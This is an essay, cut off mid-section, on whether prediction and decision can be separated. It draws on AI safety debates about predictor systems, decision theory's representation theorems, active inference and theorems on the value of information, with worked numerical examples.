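In 2019 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that very capable systems might come from prediction alone, and that this would make them safer. In self-supervised learning, developers hide part of the data and train a system to fill it in from the rest. A system that predicts the next few seconds of a film of a falling rock has to learn that rocks stop when they reach the ground. A system that fills in a missing description of a cell under a microscope has to learn biology, and it can keep improving after it has learned more biology than any human knows. Training produces a model of the world, and people then work out separately how to get useful answers from it.

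One commenter objected that finding a cure for Alzheimer's disease would require searching through a long series of logical steps, and that searches can turn up dangerous solutions. Byrnes agreed that capable predictors would search all the time. But a program that looks for a word in a document is also searching, and he thought developers could use a search algorithm they understood. He assumed that the learning algorithm would stay fixed and only the model's contents would change.

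Byrnes later added a note that this approach no longer excited him. In his later account of the human brain, reward selects thoughts as well as actions. He presents this account as his own view, not as a consensus among neuroscientists. The cortex generates a thought, such as going to the gym. Other circuits predict what the thought would lead to, and regions including the hypothalamus and brainstem use those predictions to evaluate it. If the evaluation is good, the thought persists and can control behaviour; if not, the brain discards it and generates another, such as going to a café. Byrnes cites recordings from rats at a fork in a maze, which suggest that the rats imagine one path and then the other.

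Prediction still has a separate role in this model. Someone who looks at an empty desk can't make herself believe that a cat is sitting on it, because what she has learned from her senses limits which thoughts she can have. Reward selects among the thoughts that remain. If Byrnes is right, a person could be accurate about everything she considers and still know very little about subjects she finds unpleasant. His model describes brains, however, and a machine could choose its thoughts in some other way.

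### How much of the work is prediction

In a 2023 reply to Gwern, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed that developers would build agents and that agents would be useful. But he argued that most of their intelligence would come from training a model to predict static data, because that is the most effective way to turn computing power into ability. He thought a model that needs 3.6 trillion training steps could not be trained by acting and then waiting for a reward at each step. At one second per step, this would take about 114,000 years in sequence, or 11 years with ten thousand copies working in parallel.

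Barak described the language model GPT-3.5 as an "intelligence forklift" with a light adapter that turned it into a chatbot. By his figures, developers used 99.9 percent of the computation to train the underlying model to predict text. A different adapter could turn a similar predictor into, say, a stock trader.

Barak's point about waiting matters less where a simulator can return results quickly, as in Go. A share of computation also doesn't translate directly into a share of ability, since a short period of training by reward might add something that the predictor lacked. Static data also reflect decisions, because people designed the experiments, followed up the promising ideas and chose what to write down. A model that learns from their text benefits from those decisions. He may well be right that a predictor can acquire most of its ability this way, but it can't get this benefit in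 areas that nobody has yet explored.

Another participant in the discussion accepted that training on prediction mostly produces intelligence without agency. He expected agency to appear if such training went far enough, especially if the data included the actions of earlier versions of the system. He also thought people would have strong commercial reasons to turn predictors into agents before then. Barak didn't dispute that people could turn predictors into agents.

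### Predicting people who make plans

Predicting a person's decisions may be especially hard for a predictor that makes none of its own. Several researchers discussed this problem online in the 2010s, in connection with Paul Christiano's proposal for "act-based" systems, which would defer to human judgement instead of relying on a correct theory of decision from the start. Jessica Taylor gave the example of a predictor forecasting a person's answer to a complex mathematical question. The person breaks the question into parts, and the predictor may have to do the same. If it chooses unhelpful parts, it will need a huge amount of computing power. Taylor thought that predicting the result of two weeks of human thought would require planning at least as competent as the person's own, though recognising patterns might be enough to predict the result of a minute's thought.

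Soares had argued that developers would therefore probably need to understand goal-directed reasoning before they could build such a predictor. Daniel Dewey, in *All of danieldewey's Comments + Replies*, disagreed. He expected a system to learn to predict planners without built-in planning faculties, just as it could learn to predict the weather without built-in weather faculties. Christiano answered that people reason in a goal-directed way whenever they decide which strategy to try or what to focus on. Dewey accepted that there was "something somewhat consequentialist going on during all kinds of complex computation", meaning that such computation selects steps for their expected results, but he still doubted that it needed a better decision theory. He thought it might be enough, for harder prediction tasks, to understand that a computation gives a result and gives the same result when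 run again.

Dewey accepted that complex prediction involves decisions, but thought they might be quite simple. Taylor's example of weather forecasting supports this view. A neural network could choose which simulations to run, and developers could reward it according to how much each simulation improved the forecast, so that its choices served only accuracy. Taylor also came to agree that a system could learn to plan without anyone understanding how, but did not find this reassuring. A system that was good at planning but only fair at working out what people wanted might predict their plans well in training, and later produce a competent plan for the wrong goal.

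## The view that belief and choice cannot be told apart

So far, both sides have agreed that prediction and decision are different kinds of work, and have disagreed only about whether an agent could predict without deciding. A more radical view is that no one can tell the two apart. Its supporters give three independent arguments: that beliefs mean nothing apart from the choices they explain, that planners have to predict decisions they are still making, and that a single quantity can account for both perception and action.

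### Reading probabilities off choices

A bookmaker can find out how probable a customer thinks rain is by offering her bets. In 1926 Frank Ramsey turned this idea into a general method, which Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, reconstructs. Suppose a woman values a weekend away at 10, a dinner at 6 and no prize at 0. She is indifferent between the dinner and a gamble that gives her the weekend if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. The gamble must then be worth 6 to her, so she gives rain a probability of 0.6. In general:

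P(E) = (U(middle prize) − U(worst)) / (U(best) − U(worst))

Ramsey also had a way to work out the utilities from her choices, without knowing her probabilities first.

Leonard Savage went further in 1954 and defined belief by preference. On his definition, a person thinks rain more probable than snow if she would rather receive a prize if it rains than the same prize if it snows. He proved that if a person's preferences among acts obey six axioms, she maximises expected utility under exactly one set of probabilities. Her utilities are also fixed, apart from the choice of unit and zero point. Philosophers call such a result a representation theorem. Those who take it most literally conclude that beliefs are only a convenient summary of a person's choices.

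### Two people who always choose alike

Choices may not contain enough information to fix a person's beliefs. Suppose Maya and Tom are choosing between gambles that pay in bottles of lemonade, depending on tomorrow's weather. Maya thinks a hot day and a cold day equally probable, and a bottle is worth 2 to her on a hot day and 1 on a cold one. Tom gives a hot day a probability of 2/3, and a bottle is worth 1.5 to him in any weather. A gamble that pays x bottles if the day is hot and y if it is cold has these expected utilities:

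Maya: 1/2 × 2 × x + 1/2 × 1 × y = x + y/2

Tom: 2/3 × 1.5 × x + 1/3 × 1.5 × y = x + y/2

Both agents prefer a gamble that gives 3 bottles if the day is hot to one that gives 5 if it is cold. They agree about every other gamble too, because only the product of probability and utility affects a choice, and their products are the same.

New evidence about tomorrow doesn't distinguish Maya from Tom. If both hear a forecast that is three times as likely before a hot day as before a cold one, Maya's probability of a hot day rises to 3/4 and Tom's to 6/7. A bottle promised for a hot day is then worth six times as much to both of them as one promised for a cold day. Even a proper scoring rule fails to reveal Maya's belief if it pays in lemonade. She believes the chance of a hot day is 1/2, but she would maximize her expected reward by reporting 2/3.

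Savage's method would assign 2/3 to both Tom and Maya, because it assumes that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world. That would be right for Tom but wrong for Maya. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* discusses the usual remedy, which is to describe the prizes more fully, as "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather". But Savage also requires people to rank every way of pairing prizes with states, so Maya would have to rank an act that gives her "lemonade in hot weather" on a cold day.

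### The same freedom in Jeffrey's theory

Richard Jeffrey avoided these impossible acts by letting people have preferences among ordinary propositions, including propositions about what they themselves will do. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, each weighted by its probability given the proposition:

Des(A) = Σ P(way given A) × Des(way)

In the 1960s the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that any ranking of propositions that meets certain consistency conditions has a representation of this kind. But such a ranking usually has many representations, and they may differ even on which of two propositions is more probable.

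The online essay *Probability Is Real, and Value Is Complex* uses arrows to show how different probabilities and desirabilities can give the same ranking of propositions. Each proposition is an arrow whose horizontal length is its probability and whose vertical length is its probability times its desirability, so the arrow's slope is the desirability. If two propositions can't both be true, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows. A slight rotation of all the arrows, which the essay calls a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, changes every probability and desirability, but steeper arrows remain steeper, so the ranking stays the same.

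Its example is a traveller at a fork in the road who may be in Left World or Right World. In Left World, a golden city lies to the left and bandits to the right. In Right World, a pleasant village lies to the right and a swamp to the left. Subtracting half of each arrow's vertical length from its horizontal length has the same effect as a rotation and is easier to calculate.

| Path and world | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
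|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, in Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Right, in Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| Left, in Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |
| Right, in Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |

The product of probability and desirability is the same before and after in every row. The desirability of going left rises from 0.25 to 0.29 and that of going right from −0.25 to −0.22, so the traveller still goes left. But her beliefs have become very odd. At first, her choice of path was no evidence about which world she was in. Now going left lowers the probability of Left World from 1/2 to 2/7, and going right raises it to 2/3. If her preferences are the only evidence about her beliefs, nobody can determine which description is correct.

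### Beliefs without choices

Two numbers are still distinct when we know only their product. A rectangle's area doesn't determine its length, but the rectangle still has a length, which we can measure in another way. Maya's and Tom's choices also diverge over a whole summer. Suppose that half the days are hot. Forecasters who share evidence tend to converge, so Tom's probability that the next day will be hot falls towards 1/2, and he starts to prefer 5 bottles on a cold day to 3 on a hot one, but Maya doesn't. Anyone who still claims that lemonade is worth the same to her in all weathers has to add that her forecasts stay wrong however many days she observes.

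Financial traders use both plain probabilities and probabilities weighted by value. Suppose a recession has a probability of 0.2, and an extra pound is worth twice as much in a recession as otherwise. Multiplying each probability by the relative value of a pound gives 0.4 for a recession and 0.8 for no recession, and dividing each by their sum gives 1/3 and 2/3. Ignoring interest, a contract that pays £100 in a recession should then cost about £33. A commenter on *Probability Is Real, and Value Is Complex* gives this "risk-neutral" probability as an example of how belief and value can mix. But a government planning for unemployment needs to know that recessions come one year in five, and it can't work this out from the contract's price alone.

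Probability also has justifications that don't involve preferences. In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox asked how a numerical measure of plausibility must behave. He assumed that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A. We can build up "A and B and C" in two orders, and a consistent rule has to give the same answer for both. Under some technical conditions, the only rules that do so are multiplication and rescaled versions of it. A similar argument about negation leads to the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its denial sum to 1. The earlier argument from accuracy doesn't involve preferences either, and it distinguishes Maya from Tom at the start of the summer. If half the days are hot, her average squared error is 0.25 and his is 0.28.

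These arguments establish what beliefs should be like, but not how to discover what a particular person believes. Neth thinks preferences are still useful for that, although he objects to demanding that they be fully rational. He cites an experiment in which people chose between two lotteries. The first gave a 5 percent chance of $12, a 5 percent chance of $14 and a 90 percent chance of $96. The second gave a 10 percent chance of $12, a 5 percent chance of $90 and an 85 percent chance of $96. The first is better because it is at least as likely as the second to pay any given amount or more, but most people chose the second. No one who prefers more money to less could maximise expected utility by doing so. If only perfect maximisers had probabilities, these people would have no opinions about anything, which can't be right. Expected utility theory would also be useless as advice, since it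 would apply only to people who already followed it.

Neth builds probabilities from simpler comparisons instead. If someone expects either sun or rain and is indifferent between staking a prize on one or the other, she gives each a probability of one half. A coin allows finer measurements. Suppose she thinks the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses are equally likely. If she would rather stake the prize on rain than on any 307 of the sequences, but would rather stake it on any 308 than on rain, her probability for rain lies between 0.2998 and 0.3008. The method requires her to be consistent about bets with two prizes, but allows her any preferences among more complicated gambles.

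The method would still mismeasure Maya's beliefs if every prize were worth twice as much to her on hot days. If instead cash were worth the same to her in any weather, she would prefer to stake lemonade on heat but not care where she staked money. That breaks one of Neth's axioms, so the method would give no answer rather than a wrong one. It would also fail for someone who didn't care about any prize, such as a Zen monk, an example Neth takes from Eriksson and Hájek. The monk presumably still has beliefs about the weather. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) conclude that representation theorems can neither define degrees of belief nor justify the rules of probability.

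The difficulty is smaller with a forecasting program, because it prints its probabilities and we can check them against events without giving it choices to make. The first argument therefore shows that beliefs can be hard to infer from behaviour, but not that an agent can't have beliefs separate from its choices.

### Planning a blog post one piece at a time

One of the replies to Yudkowsky in December 2025 raised a problem that arises however we define belief. Its author accepted that prediction and planning are distinct for an agent with, say, three hypotheses and a handful of possible actions. But nobody choosing what to write in a blog post can consider every possible string of characters. A writer has to ask about parts of the post, such as whether to aim it at readers like Alice or readers like Bob, and whether to include a certain idea X. Suppose the post would be worth this much to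 her:

| | Include X | Leave X out |
|---|---|---|
| Write for Alice | 10 | 4 |
| Write for Bob | 2 | 7 |

To choose her readers, she needs to predict whether the post will contain X. If she gives this a probability of p, writing for Alice has an expected value of 4 + 6p and writing for Bob has 7 − 5p, so Alice is the better choice when p is above 3/11. But she also chooses whether to include X, and for that she needs to predict which reader she will be writing for. She should include X only if the probability that she is writing for Alice is above 5/11.

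Suppose she first predicts that she will leave X out. She then decides to write for Bob, so she leaves X out. Her prediction was correct, but the post is worth 7 when it could have been worth 10. If she had first predicted that she would include X, that prediction would also have been correct. *On decision-prediction fixed points*, a short online essay, suggests that agents who predict themselves will often face several such self-confirming predictions, and that their real decision is which one to make true.

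The writer could compare four possible posts directly, but 30 yes-or-no questions would produce more than a billion. The reply described alternating between treating a part of the plan as a choice and treating it as a fact to predict. Longer projects have the same structure. A programmer who intends to write an ambitious version of some software should redesign its foundations at once, but she may learn from the early work whether that version is feasible. Yudkowsky had blamed this entanglement of prediction and choice on the poor design of the human brain, but the reply suggested that other intelligences might well develop it too. Another participant argued that it could be unavoidable, because an agent's choices become harder to predict as the agent becomes more intelligent.

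This is a good objection to the claim that an agent can finish predicting before it starts to decide. AIXI can do so only because its planner examines every sequence of actions. A limited planner has to make some forecasts about itself and revise them as its plans change. But the example also shows why prediction and decision need different standards. When the writer settles on Bob without X, her prediction is perfectly accurate but her decision is poor. To choose between the two consistent plans, she can use the values in the table but not the accuracy of her predictions.

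### Probabilities for one's own acts

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether someone who is still deciding whether to take an umbrella can think it, say, 70 percent probable that she will. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that she can't in any useful sense. Levi's slogan for this view was that deliberation crowds out prediction.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses a bet to argue that a person should not assign probabilities to the options she is choosing between. Suppose the walker prefers taking the umbrella to leaving it, and someone offers her a bet that pays £10 if she takes it. She should pay any price below £10, because she can then take the umbrella, which she prefers anyway, and make a profit. If her probability is the price she will pay for each pound the bet pays out, she must be certain that she will take the umbrella. Levi holds that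 an option must be a serious possibility for the person choosing, so leaving the umbrella is no longer an option. A rule telling her to choose the best option would then have nothing to exclude.

*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) criticises the argument, in a passage that Levi quotes, on the ground that anyone who doubts that she will go through with the act may refuse to risk money on it. Levi answered that "take the bet and the umbrella" is a single option under her control, so there is no room for doubt. But if so, the price she will pay for the bet measures her control over the umbrella, not her opinion about what she will do. The argument seems to show that betting is a poor guide to beliefs about one's own acts, which is also a difficulty for anyone who defines belief by betting.

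Spohn and Levi also argue that the probabilities an agent assigns to her own options while deliberating would be useless. James Joyce, quoted in Askell's *Does Deliberation Limit Prediction?* (2019), agrees that "I will probably do this, so I should" is bad reasoning, but points out that expected utility doesn't allow it. The value of taking an umbrella depends on the chance of rain if the agent takes it, and that chance is the same whether she is 10 percent or 90 percent sure that she will, so the probabilities are harmless. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, adds that people may well have beliefs they don't need for the choice in front of them. He is confident today that he will choose a drink with caffeine tomorrow, and after choosing it he will be confident that he did. If Levi were right, that confidence would disappear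 at the moment of choice and then return, and no rule for updating on evidence would explain either change. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, similarly objects that such gaps would threaten the foundations of Bayesian epistemology every time anyone made a decision.

Askell gives a case in which predictions about an act matter to the person choosing. Bob enjoys proving people wrong. If he learns that someone gives him at least a 50 percent chance of doing something, he doesn't do it. If the chance is lower, he does. A machine that predicts Bob with 99 percent accuracy when he can't see its predictions will always be wrong when he can. If Bob is equally good at predicting himself, he has the same problem. This limits how accurate a prediction can be when it affects what it predicts. But the machine fails because Bob chooses after seeing its prediction, so his choice is not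 itself a prediction.

*Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026), a draft for the Aristotelian Society, distinguishes predicting from deciding by the question a person is answering. Someone who predicts that she will lose a tennis match considers evidence, such as her opponent's strength. Someone who decides to lose considers what she would gain by losing. Both end up expecting a loss, but for different kinds of reason. Being certain of what one will decide doesn't replace deciding. In one example, a woman's best friend is sure that the woman will adopt a child. The woman trusts her friend and becomes sure too, but she hasn't yet seen the reasons that will persuade her, and she still has to decide.

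In another example, someone has a 30 percent chance of developing a fatal illness, and nothing he does can change that chance. Although his future is uncertain, he has no decision to make about the illness. The woman still has a decision to make because her future depends on it, even though that future is certain. Levi assumes in his argument that a choice remains open only while its result is in doubt, but if Hieronymi is right, it is open as long as the result depends on the person choosing.

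Her account also allows predictions to serve as reasons for decisions. In a well-known example from this debate, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He has good reason to write the review but predicts that he never will, so he should probably decline. His prediction is one of his reasons for declining, but he still has to make the decision.

Liu and Price (2018), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, regard much of the dispute as a matter of terminology or of which model of an agent one uses. Neither side supports the claim that prediction and decision are the same. Levi and Spohn separate the two so sharply that they think a person cannot predict an act while deciding whether to do it, while their critics think she can. Levi's position also permits the blog writer's method. He allows people to assign probabilities to acts they are not deliberating about, so she can predict whether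 she will include X while she chooses her readers, and stop predicting it when she starts deciding whether to include it.

### Active inference

The third argument comes from neuroscience. In the podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (AXRP, 2024), Kulveit describes an account of perception in which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input, down to how active each light-sensitive cell in the eye will be, and passes on only the difference between the prediction and the signal. On an older account, the brain processes sensory signals in stages until it has an abstract description of the scene.

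Active inference extends this account to action. An agent can reduce the difference by changing its prediction, or by acting so that the prediction comes true. To choose between plans, it gives each plan π a score:

score(π) = E[ln q(s given o, π) − ln q(s given π)] + E[ln p*(o)]

Here s is the hidden state of the world, o is what the agent will observe, and q stands for the agent's probabilities. The first term is the expected gain in information, and the second is the expected match with the agent's preferences. The distribution p* represents those preferences by giving high probability to the observations the agent prefers. Supporters take the equation to show that exploring, predicting and pursuing goals are parts of one process.

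The two levers from the discussion of AIXI illustrate this. The right-hand lever gives a certain 0.5, and the left-hand lever either always gives 1, with probability 0.4, or always gives 0. Pulling the left-hand lever would reveal which, and so gives 0.67 nats of information. If p* is proportional to e raised to the power of the reward, the left-hand lever scores 0.67 + 0.4 = 1.07 and the right-hand lever scores 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, leaving out a constant that is the same for both. The agent therefore pulls the left-hand lever even in the last round, when it can't use what it learns, whereas AIXI would take the certain 0.5.

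The designer can correct this by making the preferences stronger. If every reward counts ten times as much in p*, the scores are 4.67 and 5, and the agent pulls the right-hand lever. The agent switches levers when rewards count about 6.7 times as much. The information gain stays at 0.67 because it depends on the agent's probabilities and not on its preferences. The designer can calculate it without knowing p* and add the preference term afterwards. Adding two quantities doesn't make them one thing, which is the point of Yudkowsky's joke about the town that added its elevation to its population. The sum can still be useful for choosing between plans, and every agent that explores needs some exchange rate between information and reward.

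Supporters have a better argument in the second term, since p* is itself a probability distribution and the theory treats preferences as a kind of prediction. A thermostat set to 20 degrees could be said to "predict" 20 degrees and make this true by turning on the heating. But q and p* have different functions, so the agent must respond differently when observations don't match them. If the room is at 17 degrees, a forecaster who predicted 20 should lower her forecast, while the thermostat should keep its setting and heat the room. An agent built on the equation must likewise revise q when observations contradict it but leave p* unchanged, or it would come to prefer whatever happened to it.

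A related proposal uses prediction methods to make plans. The agent assumes that it will succeed, works out what it probably did, and does that. Suppose it needs $200 for rent. It could stake its last $25 on a gamble with a 1 in 16 chance of winning enough, or enter tomorrow's winning lottery numbers, which it knows. If it acted at random, it would gamble half the time and enter the right numbers one time in a million. Given success, it is about 31,000 times as likely to have gambled as to have entered the numbers, so it gambles. Each time the calculation is repeated, starting from the previous result, those odds are divided by 16, and the lottery becomes the likelier choice on the fifth pass. The same methods can therefore both predict and plan, but they produce plans only because someone has specified what counts as success, and the plans are bad unless success gets more weight than it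 would in a forecast.

The brain may well share machinery between prediction and planning. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky says he sometimes gets out of bed by forming an image of doing so and letting it turn into movement. The image feels like a prediction, but he regards it as a plan because its role is to control his muscles. He denies that the resemblance reveals any deep law about prediction and planning. His counterexample is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, which kept the two entirely separate.

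Deep Blue shows that planning doesn't have to work like prediction. But chess is an easy case, because its rules determine exactly what each move does to the board. An agent in an unfamiliar world often has to act just to find out how things work, which Deep Blue never had to do.

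## Choosing which experiments to run

A doctor may have to order a test before she can tell whether a treatment will help. Every test uses money, time or blood, so she can't order them all. She may not be able to choose well among them without knowing what matters to the patient.

### Good's theorem

Suppose a patient has a 0.3 chance of being ill. Treatment has side effects, so it has a utility of 80 for him if he is ill and 70 if he is well. Waiting has a utility of 0 if he is ill and 100 if he is well. The expected utility of treating is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 70 = 73, and the expected utility of waiting is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 100 = 70, so without further evidence the doctor should treat him.

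Test A is positive for 90 percent of ill people and negative for 80 percent of well people. A positive result would raise the probability of illness to 0.27/0.41 = 0.66, and she should still treat him. A negative result would lower it to 0.03/0.59 = 0.05, and she should wait. If she follows this plan, his expected utility is 0.27 × 80 + 0.14 × 70 + 0.56 × 100 = 87.4. The value of information is the difference between choosing after the result and choosing now:

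value of test = Σ P(result) × max EU(act given result) − max EU(act)

Test A is worth 87.4 − 73 = 14.4 to him. A perfect test would give an expected value of 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 100 = 94, so no test for this illness can be worth more than 94 − 73 = 21 to him.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that this value is never negative when the evidence is free. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) sets out the proof, and the doctor's numbers make it easy to follow. Each entry below is the sum of probability times utility over the ways a result can occur, given the act in that row.

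| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 31.4 | 41.6 | 73 |
| Wait | 14 | 56 | 70 |

If the doctor chooses now, she has to pick one row and take its total. If she waits for the result, she can take the larger entry in each column, which gives 31.4 + 56 = 87.4. The largest entry in a column is at least as large as the entry from any row, so the sum of the column maxima can't be smaller than the best row total. The same argument works for any number of acts, results and hypotheses. The two sums are equal only if one row is best in every column, so that no result would change her choice.

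Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. If probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, then a gambler who uses only half of what she knows about a horse gets a probability that is just as correct, relative to that half, as the one she would get by using everything. The puzzle was why she should use everything. Good answered that she can expect to choose better if she does. Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of the theorem in two manuscript pages from the 1920s, which Skyrms describes in *The Value of Knowledge*, and Torsell finds another version in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

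The theorem also covers an agent that only makes forecasts. If the act is to report a probability and the utility is a proper score, free evidence can't lower the expected score. So when evidence is free, a forecaster should run every experiment, and she doesn't need to know anyone's goals to decide that. She needs a way to rank experiments only when she can't run them all.

### More bits and less utility

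An obvious way to rank experiments without reference to a goal is by how much uncertainty they remove. Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits, where p is the probability of "yes". Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The uncertainty about the patient's illness starts at 0.88 bits. A negative result on test A would lower this to 0.29, while a positive result would raise it slightly, to 0.93. The average, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.55, so test A removes 0.33 bits on average.

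Now suppose that half of all people carry a harmless genetic marker that is unrelated to the illness and makes no difference to the treatment. Test B reveals whether the patient has it. This removes one bit of uncertainty, three times as much as test A, but has no value to the patient because neither result would change what the doctor does. If the doctor can order only one test, she should order A, whereas a predictor rewarded for every bit it gains about the illness and the marker together would order B.

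The predictor's designers could correct this by rewarding it only for reducing uncertainty about the illness. They would need to know that the illness matters and the marker doesn't, which is some information about the goal, but they wouldn't need the patient's utilities. The predictor can still choose the wrong test, though. Test C is positive for only 60 percent of ill people but never for a well person. It removes 0.39 bits of uncertainty about the illness, more than test A, yet the patient's expected utility with it is 0.18 × 80 + 0.7 × 100 = 84.4, which is less than with test A. This is because test C misses more ill people, and missing the illness lowers this patient's utility by 80, while treating him needlessly lowers it by only 30.

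Another patient with the same symptoms might prefer test C. Suppose his only treatment is an operation, worth 80 if he is ill and 0 if he is well.

| Test | Bits about the illness | Bits about illness and marker | First patient's expected utility | Second patient's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 73 | 70 |
| A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 87.4 | 77.6 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 73 | 70 |
| C | 0.39 | 0.39 | 84.4 | 84.4 |

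The bits favour the second patient because they measure the value of information to an agent whose goal is a high logarithmic score, so they aren't a neutral measure. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) shows that when the act is a forecast and the loss is logarithmic, values of information become entropies and mutual information.

A separate planner could still choose the test using only the predictor's probabilities, as AIXI's planner does. But the predictor would have to forecast the results of every combination of tests the doctor might order. There are about 75 million ways to choose five tests from a hundred, so a limited predictor would have to leave most of them out.

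### Experiments that are better for every goal

Some experiments can be compared without knowing the agent's goal. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* compares two tests for which of two states is true. Whichever state is true, one test is right 80 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. Anyone with the better test can imitate the worse one by reversing a third of its results at random, since 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. So whatever her goal, she can do at least as well with the better test. Statisticians call the worse test a garbling of the better one.

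The statistician David Blackwell proved that the reverse is also true. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines one experiment as more informative than another if, for every possible set of actions and losses, someone using it can achieve any expected losses achievable with the other. The paper proves that when there are only two hypotheses, the less informative experiment must be a garbling of the more informative one. Two other mathematicians proved the result for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) then gave a general proof. So if test X is not a garbling of test Y, X is the better choice for some goal.

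With two hypotheses, tests can be compared by two kinds of error. If a doctor refuses to treat any well person, test C lets her find 60 percent of the ill, and test A lets her find none, because some of its positive results are false. If she will accept treating 20 percent of well people, test A lets her find 90 percent of the ill. With test C, she could treat that many well people only by also treating a random fifth of the people who test negative, which would bring her to 68 percent of the ill. Each test finds more ill people at one of the two levels, so neither is a garbling of the other, and choosing between them requires a goal.

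Experiments are often comparable when there are only two hypotheses. If we draw the error rates of two yes-or-no tests at random, keeping only tests that are better than guessing, there is a two-in-three chance that one is a garbling of the other. Comparable pairs soon become rare as the number of hypotheses grows. If a patient may have flu, malaria or neither, neither a flu test nor a malaria test is a garbling of the other, however accurate they are.

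Blackwell's theorem has a third form that matters more for predictors. Any concave function of the probabilities can serve as a measure of uncertainty, and entropy is one example. QuantEcon explains that one experiment is more informative than another exactly when it reduces expected uncertainty at least as much on every such measure. When two experiments can't be ranked, each reduces expected uncertainty more than the other on some measure.

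The logarithmic and Brier scores can also rank experiments differently. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight and a forecaster may question one of two witnesses. Ann is right 80 percent of the time. Ben saw the coin with probability 0.3 and otherwise says he doesn't know. Ben's answer removes 0.30 bits of uncertainty on average and Ann's removes 0.28, so a forecaster with a logarithmic score should ask Ben. The expected Brier penalty is 0.175 after asking Ben and 0.16 after asking Ann, so a forecaster with a Brier score should ask Ann.

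Both rules still favour the same forecast once the evidence is in, but they favour gathering different evidence. This is a problem for the idea that a limited predictor can guide its own inquiries by accuracy as a single, goal-free standard. The designers have to choose a rule, and their choice affects what the predictor finds out. The choice matters much less for a predictor that receives its data from someone else.

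### When looking makes things worse

Good assumed that gathering evidence does not reduce utility. But if test A reduced the patient's utility by 15 units, the doctor should treat him without it. Processing evidence also takes time and effort, and Neth remarks that nobody thinks you have to read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner. Icard (2014) proposes in *The Algorithmic Mind* that thinking can count as a kind of experiment. Thinking also takes time and effort, so the same limit applies to it.

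The theorem still holds when the evidence is merely biased. A doctor who knows that a laboratory reports too many positives can allow for it, and at worst she can ignore the report. But Neth points out that Good's theorem does require the agent to be certain she will respond to the evidence correctly. In Neth's example a woman, also called Ann, knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice. She can bet on heads or tails for the second toss, winning $1 if right and losing $2 if wrong, or decline to bet. Either bet loses 50 cents on average, so she would decline. Someone now offers to tell her the result of the first toss. She thinks there is a small probability ε that she would then commit the gambler's fallacy, become 90 percent sure that the second toss will come out the other way, and bet on it. Hearing the result can't help her, and its expected value is −ε/2 dollars. If ε is 0.1, she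 should pay up to five cents to avoid hearing the result.

The argument holds even if Ann is a perfect reasoner, as long as she isn't sure that she is. It also gives teachers a reason to grade papers without looking at the names, since a teacher may suspect that a student's earlier A will influence her more than it should.

A forecaster with no bets to make would have the same reason to refuse to hear the evidence. If Ann's only task were to forecast the second toss, the fallacy would lower her expected logarithmic score from −0.69 to −1.20. Any agent that only approximates its posterior should allow for such mistakes, so a resource-bounded predictor can't simply make it a rule to accept all free evidence.

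A wrong model does similar damage, and the agent may not suspect that it is wrong. Xu describes a driver who is considering a lane change and may see a truck brake. The truck brakes 10 percent of the time. A hidden car is cutting in 15 percent of the time overall, but 60 percent of the time when the truck brakes. Changing lanes gains 1 if the truck is braking and no car is cutting in, and loses 1 otherwise. Staying put gains 0. A driver who can't see the truck should stay put. A driver who sees it brake, but doesn't connect this with the hidden car, expects to gain 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 by changing lanes, but actually loses 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 on average. Over all occasions, including those when the truck doesn't brake, seeing the truck lowers her average payoff by 0.02.

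Xu calls this the value of perception without prediction and proves that the value of perception and prediction together is never negative. In the example, the combined value is zero because a driver who understands why trucks brake will stay put whether or not she looks. The first driver's mistaken probabilities led her to expect a gain from looking, so Good's theorem holds for her expectations but not for her results.

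The theorem also assumes that a test does not change what it tests. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks it by lighting it, which uses it up.

Finally, whether the theorem holds depends on the theory of choice. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A psychologist has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that he would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Suppose she is right 90 percent of the time and he judges an act by how good it would be to learn that he had done it, as in Jeffrey's theory. Taking the opaque box alone is then worth $900,000 to him. If he looks inside first, he will take both boxes whatever he sees. He knows this in advance, and the news that he takes both boxes is worth only $101,000, so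 Skyrms concludes that he will refuse to look. On Savage's theory, which separates acts from states of the world, his choice can't affect what is in the box, and looking does him no harm.

### How much choosing the data saves

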